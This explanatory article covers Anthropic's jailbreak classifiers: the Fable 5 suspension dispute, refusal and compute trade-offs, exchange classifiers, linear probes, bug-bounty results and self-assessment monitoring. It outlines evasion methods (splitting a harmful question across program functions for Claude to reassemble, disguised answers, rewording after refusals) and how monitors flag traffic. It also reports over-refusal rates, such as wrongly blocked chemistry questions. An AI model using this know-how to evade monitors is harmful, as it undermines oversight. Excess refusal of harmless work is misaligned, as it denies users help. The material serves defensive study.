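Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), arguing that a narrow potential jailbreak did not justify recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said testers had not found a universal jailbreak, though somebody probably would eventually. In later tests, Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could reproduce the code.

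Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic's defence was that the jailbreak was narrow and that it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. The second claim is much better evidence that the jailbreak was harmless, because a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous if a single answer reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software. The bug bounty's finding that nobody got all ten questions answered is similarly weak evidence about the danger from someone who needed only the easiest one.

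A draft severity scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return rates cybersecurity jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for (their breadth), how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easily attackers can find them. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, however broad it is. Reviewers can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if it produces something severe enough, such as a critical new vulnerability in widely used software.

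The dispute is weaker evidence about how the government judges jailbreaks. Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, and most of the public technical account comes from the company. The software developer Simon Willison quoted a news report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested the solution might be an "attitude fix". The decision may therefore have reflected the government's relations with Anthropic as well as the jailbreak.

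## What the protection costs in refused requests and computing

### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a classifier's blocking threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests. Even a small error rate can produce many mistaken blocks, because harmless conversations vastly outnumber attacks. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is an attack and the classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of the others. A million conversations would include ten attacks, and the classifier would block about 500 harmless conversations. Even if it caught all ten attacks, about 98% of its blocks would be mistakes.

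Sharma and colleagues therefore fixed the acceptable level of false alarms first, then looked for the strongest protection within it. They used two public data sets: WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and OR-Bench, a test of how often models refuse harmless requests. They set three limits:

- On WildChat conversations with several turns, the classifiers could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the refusal rate.
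- On single WildChat questions, the false-alarm rate could be at most 5%.
- On OR-Bench, the classifiers could add at most 5 percentage points.

The team tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within these limits. They had to choose the two thresholds together because both classifiers add to the number of harmless requests blocked.

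### Refusals in the 2025 systems

The 2025 paper gives refusal rates for three systems, all measured on traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

| System | Subject | Refusals | How the team tested its robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | About 44% | Human attackers |
| Improved CBRN version | CBRN weapons | About 1.74% | A sample of those attackers' prompts |
| Chemical-weapons version | Chemical weapons only | 0.38 points more than without classifiers | Machine-generated jailbreaks |

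Better training and new thresholds cut the refusal rate from 44% to 1.74%. The team had set the prototype's thresholds for robustness and accepted that it would refuse far too many requests. The later figure of 0.38 percentage points is less informative about the method because that system covered only chemical weapons and the figure excludes requests that Claude would have refused anyway. For protection against all CBRN weapons, 1.74%, or about one request in 57, is the better guide to how often the 2025 method refused requests.

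The 0.38-point rise amounts to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample. Anthropic said in its post for general readers that the difference was not statistically significant. The classifiers could still affect users, since adding a classifier can only add refusals, but 5,000 conversations are too few to measure such a rare event precisely.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. When Sharma and colleagues tried 1,000 chemistry questions from WildChat, Claude itself refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase in refusals on general traffic. The team chose the questions by topic and didn't check that each was harmless, so a few of the refusals may have been justified.

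The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry exam questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26.05% of those in the more advanced GPQA. The 0.38-point figure therefore understates how often a working chemist would have been wrongly refused. Sharma and colleagues attributed the errors to the classifiers' limited understanding of difficult chemistry. In a separate experiment, larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

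### Where the 23.7% comes from

The team estimated the compute overhead from Anthropic's prices instead of measuring computing time. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average answer 607. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the guarded model, cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the basis of the classifiers, cost $0.80 and $4. These prices give the following costs for 1,000 average exchanges:

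| | Reading | Writing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded model | $57.97 | $9.11 | $67.08 |
| Input classifier | $15.46 | Less than $0.01 | $15.46 |
| Output classifier | $0.49 | None | $0.49 |

The classifiers cost $15.95 in total, or 23.8% of $67.08, which nearly matches the published figure of 23.7%. The input classifier's reading accounts for 97% of the extra cost.

The overhead therefore depends heavily on prompt length. For a 200-token question with a 600-token answer, the overhead at the same prices is only about 7%. It also depends on classifier size. The prototype's classifiers, which were as large as the model they guarded, would have added about 89%.

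The estimate uses prices as a simplified measure of computing. It also assumes that the output classifier reads each answer once, after it is complete, while the real one reads the answer as it appears. The second simplification probably matters less, because the output classifier adds so little to the total.

### Reading the question and answer together

The redesign that Cunningham and colleagues published in January 2026 began as a fix for a security problem, and at first the fix meant the system needed more computing. Besides getting Claude to disguise its answers, attackers had learned to split a harmful question into pieces, for example by hiding each piece in a different function of a long program, and tell Claude to reassemble the question and answer it. The input classifier missed these attacks because each piece was harmless on its own.

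The team replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then reads each new batch of tokens together with the question as Claude writes. A disguised answer is easier to recognise next to the instructions for disguising it, and a question split into parts often becomes recognisable once Claude starts to reassemble it. The existing input classifier could do this without special training.

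This took about 50% more computing than the two separate classifiers, because a Haiku-sized model now processed the answers as well. The previous system had used a smaller model for that.

To reduce the computing required, the team added a smaller classifier, about a third the size of the main one, to check everything first. It passes suspicious exchanges to the main classifier instead of refusing them, so a false alarm at this stage uses some extra computing but doesn't affect the user. The team could therefore set a low threshold for flagging exchanges, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second check.

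The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. The two-stage design accounts for only part of that reduction, since a newer, more efficient second-stage classifier would have cut compute threefold by itself. The small first classifier still had to process everything, and it accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute.

### Using the guarded model's own computations

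The final version replaces this first classifier with a linear probe. As Claude reads and writes, it produces large sets of numbers, called activations, at every token. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

pₜ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−zₜ))

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The raw score zₜ can be any number. The second line turns it into pₜ, a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

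Because Claude has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrated this with Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate classifier would take about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

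A single token can produce a high score by accident, and in a streaming system one high score is enough to stop an answer. During training, the team therefore averaged the raw scores over the last 16 tokens:

average score = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) ÷ 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score −4. Without averaging, the score of 8 would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average of all 16 scores is −3.25, which gives about 4%. Harmful instructions normally continue for many tokens, so they still raise the average. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens, which requires storing only one number.

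Probes had improved since 2025, when Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that a linear probe performed only about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. By 2026, with averaging and the new training loss described earlier, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 stopped almost as many recorded jailbreaks as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, the same kind that had caused trouble in 2025.

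When the probe's score is high enough, the system calls on the Haiku 4.5 classifier and combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a classifier caught more jailbreaks than either did alone. Two classifiers tended to rank the same attacks as most suspicious, while the probe's rankings differed more from theirs. The "Swiss cheese" model relies on this kind of difference.

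Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. That is plausible, but the tests of the probe alone used recorded jailbreaks, so they can't show how it would perform against someone trying to evade it.

### Comparing the four systems

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each version. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of eight CBRN questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

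| System | Guarded model | Relative cost of the safeguards | Refusals on real traffic | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two-stage system | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

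Replacing the first classifier with a probe removed 77% of the computing used by the two-stage system, and the share of traffic sent to the second check fell from about 10% to 5.5%. Together, these changes reduce the computing needed by a factor of about eight, as the table shows.

The 3.5 in the table is a percentage of the old safeguards' running cost, not of Claude's. If the old safeguards added about 24% to the cost of running the guarded model, the new ones would add about 0.8%. Anthropic estimates roughly 1% for Claude Opus 4 traffic. The percentage would be higher for a model that is cheaper to run, because the second-stage classifier would cost the same.

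The improvement in refusals is smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reported, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was measured for the 2025 chemical-weapons system on a sample of 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05% comes from a month of traffic in December 2025, when the new system ran in the background without blocking anything. The fairer baseline is the older design's 0.073% in the same comparison, which makes the drop about a third.

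Both intermediate systems refused a smaller share of queries than the final one. Moving from the two-stage system to the probe raised refusals from 0.036% to 0.050% but brought the eightfold reduction in computing. That is probably worthwhile, since the higher rate is still only one query in 2,000. The systems guarded different models at different times, though, so part of the increase may come from differences in traffic. Anthropic's post describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues measured the share of all queries that the system would have refused, some of which may have been real attacks.

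The evidence for better robustness is weaker because the counts are small. The final system had 5 high-risk vulnerabilities per million queries, compared with 19 for the old design. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to the new one about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries and lowers that probability to about 4.5%. All three read questions and answers together, so the pooled result is better evidence that doing so helps, but the data can't show that the final system is more robust than the other two.

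These calculations treat every query as an equally good attempt, which is unrealistic because one skilled person may send thousands. The team also changed the test conditions before testing the two-stage system. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks while lowering them for narrower ones. The sample rubrics probably helped attackers, while the lower rewards may have discouraged them from reporting partial successes.

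Universal jailbreaks became harder to find but did not disappear. After 100 hours, attackers found one that got past the exchange classifier on all the questions. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

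### Stricter thresholds for newer models

A low refusal rate in one domain doesn't guarantee a low rate in another. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5's safeguards cautious at launch, accepting that they would catch some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many queries and the safeguards also covered cybersecurity, where code for testing a system's defences can look much like code for attacking it.

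Anthropic also made each false alarm less disruptive. When the safeguards triggered, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, so a user with a harmless question could still get help. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent blocking than on Claude Opus 5. The company kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at cyberattacks.

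### Letting Claude assess its own conversations

The speakers in the video recommended combining the classifiers with monitoring, which doesn't have to be done while the user waits. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a way to do this with little extra computing, which Anthropic had used since June. After each answer, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation.

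The method takes little extra computing, for much the same reason as the probe. Claude has just processed the conversation and its intermediate results are still in memory, so it has to process only the new instruction and write a few tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), put the extra computing at less than 2%.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, so they don't count misuse that both missed. But Zhang and colleagues report that the method uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not found.

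A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking, since it is 20 times the refusal rate of the January system. It is more acceptable for monitoring, because a false alarm doesn't interrupt the user. According to 凤凰网, the system groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in one day to the safety team. A single mistaken flag is therefore unlikely to lead to an investigation, and the system has many chances to flag someone who spends weeks asking about a weapon.

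According to the same report, Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to block answers because live blocking reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54% in a test. Attackers learned from each refusal to try a different wording. When the check runs in the background, they get no such feedback, but they do get their answer, and the safety team can act only afterwards.
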